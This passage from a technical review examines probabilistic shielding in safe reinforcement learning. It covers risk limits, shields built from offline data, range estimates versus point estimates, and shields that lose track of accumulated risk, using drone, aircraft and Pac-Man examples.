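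The same effect appears more gradually in Gravity. A shield with a 6-step horizon and a 5% limit allows a new 5% risk at every step. An agent that took the full 5% risk in each successive block of six steps would fail in about 57% of 100-step episodes, even if the model were exact. Longer horizons reduced the risk but also cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

A longer horizon barely changed the aircraft results, because those episodes end after 20 steps. This rules out a short horizon as the reason for the 8.3%.

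### Shields built from existing data

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a cautious shield from a fixed set of recorded runs. The agent then learns a new policy from the same recordings without acting in the environment, so nobody has to decide how much it may explore. The designer must know which states can follow each action and which states are unsafe. The program uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute ranges for the transition probabilities, with 90% confidence that all the ranges are correct.

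Galesloot and colleagues test learning algorithms that try to improve on the policy that produced the recorded data. One of them, SPIBB, copies the old policy wherever there are too few data to improve on it. This is dangerous if the old policy was unsafe, so they also remove the forbidden actions from it.

The results from 1,000 repetitions on each of four benchmarks are reported as rewards instead of violation rates. In these benchmarks, only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a policy with a negative average must sometimes reach one. A policy with a positive average may also reach unsafe states. For example, if a policy earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 1 for falling into a hole, it averages 0.3 when it reaches the goal 60% of the time and falls 30% of the time.

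With this reservation, the shields seem to have helped most when data were scarce:

- On Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes, shielded policies almost never had a negative average. With few data, they avoided the holes but did not reach the goal either.
- In a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs.
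- In randomly generated MDPs, the shielded policies started slightly below zero, so some of them did reach unsafe states. Many actions there carry an unavoidable risk of a trap, and it is unclear how much of the remaining danger came from the estimates.

A shield can also become less strict as its data improve, because the ranges shrink, the worst-case risks fall, and more actions pass the same limit. In some benchmarks, the old policy with its forbidden actions removed did worse with larger datasets because it lost the unintended safety margin that wide ranges had provided.

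*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* provides a more direct comparison between ranges and single estimates. The program draws between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state from a simulator, then builds the shield before the agent starts training. Every action receives the same number of samples, which removes the cause of the shield's bias toward familiar routes in the aircraft task. But this requires a simulator that can start from any state, a requirement Brorholt and colleagues deliberately avoid. It also takes a lot of data. For a Pac-Man model with 4,624 states and four moves in each, 20,000 samples per move would require about 370 million simulated steps.

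The experiments tested four shields in six environments. One shield used the exact model, one used single estimates of the probabilities, and two used ranges. The single estimates are the observed frequencies, so an outcome that never occurred in the samples has a probability of zero. With small to moderate samples, the shield based on these estimates frequently failed to meet the required level of safety, although its agents often earned high rewards. The shields with ranges met the requirement at every sample size for which the program could build them. When there were too few samples, as in a slippery version of Pac-Man, the program found no shield that met the requirement and so produced none. The methods of Brorholt and colleagues and of Galesloot and colleagues would instead have fallen back on the least risky actions.

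These results support the use of ranges, but the tests were too small to verify strict limits. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, so a single violation changes the measured rate by 6.7 percentage points, more than the 5% limit in the ordinary Pac-Man task. Averaging the results over training and three repetitions reduces this noise, but not enough to reliably distinguish a 4% rate from a 6% rate. In four of the six environments the limit was 50%, which is much easier to both check and meet.

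One of the two shields with ranges assumes a minimum probability for every possible transition instead of using a list of possible successors. Suppose the minimum is 5% and an action has had the same outcome in every trial. At the 0.01% error level used above, 194 trials are enough to show that this outcome has a probability of more than 95%, so the shield rules out any other outcome. But if a gust strikes on 0.5% of flights, there is a 38% chance that 194 flights include none. The shield then treats the gust as impossible, and the ranges offer no protection because they depend on the incorrect 5% minimum.

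Ranges also fail if the probabilities change. Suppose a drone meets 50 gusts in 5,000 flights in calm weather, then another 50 in 500 flights in a storm. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the pooled data with δ = 5% gives a range of 0 to 3.6%, but the risk in the storm is about 10%. More calm flights would narrow the range without making it more accurate.

### Risks that a shield forgets

In Könighofer and colleagues' four-step example, a shield with an accurate model exceeded its limit because it ignored past risks. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, in which a drone passes three gaps in a row. Flying through any of them carries a 10% risk of a crash. The drone can take a safe detour around each of the first two gaps but not around the third. The limit on the risk of a crash over the whole flight is 20%.

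At the first gap, a shield without memory calculates the risk of flying through and then acting as safely as possible. This is 10% plus 90% of the 10% risk at the third gap, or 19%, so the shield allows the drone through. The calculation at the second gap is the same, so the drone may fly through all three gaps, with a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Whether the second gap is acceptable depends on what the drone did at the first, which the shield does not record.

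The shields of Brorholt and colleagues and of Galesloot and colleagues both have this weakness, so the rate of unsafe episodes can exceed the limit they set.

Heck and colleagues propose a shield that keeps a running total of the extra risk. The safest flight has a risk of 10%, so the drone has 10 points to spare. Flying through the first gap uses up 9 of them. Flying through the second would add 90% of 9, or 8.1 points, but only 1 is left, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays at 19%.

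This shield can still fail because it observes only the path the agent takes. Suppose a coin toss sends a drone to one of two yards, each with one safe action and one that always causes a crash, and the crash risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one yard stays within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both always crashes. The shield cannot determine from the drone's action in one yard what it would have done in the other. Allowing the fatal action in both yards would therefore permit a crash risk of 100%, while blocking it in either would interfere with a policy that was within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there are environments in which no shield can both enforce the limit and avoid interfering with any policy that meets it.

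The timing of updates matters for the same reason. Heck and colleagues also describe a shield that gradually allows more actions, checking each time that the total risk stays within the limit. It must wait until an episode ends before using a new permission. If it updated mid-flight, it could allow the crash in whichever yard the drone had landed, and the overall risk would again be 100%.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the difficulty by making the agent divide a risk budget among the possible next states before it knows which will occur. In the coin-toss example, the agent has to decide before the toss which yard it will be allowed to crash in. At the three gaps, the drone starts with a budget of 20%. If it flies through the first, the 10% crash risk leaves at most 11.1% for the rest of the flight, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 ≈ 0.2. Flying through the second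 gap would require 19%, so the drone has to take the detour.

That method needs exact probabilities, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends it to ranges. Suppose the data show only that the risk at each gap is between 8% and 12%. The shield assumes the worst case, in which flying through the first gap would leave a budget of 9.1%, less than the 12% needed for the unavoidable third gap. The drone now has to take both detours, although the true risk of 10% would have allowed it to fly through one of the first two gaps.
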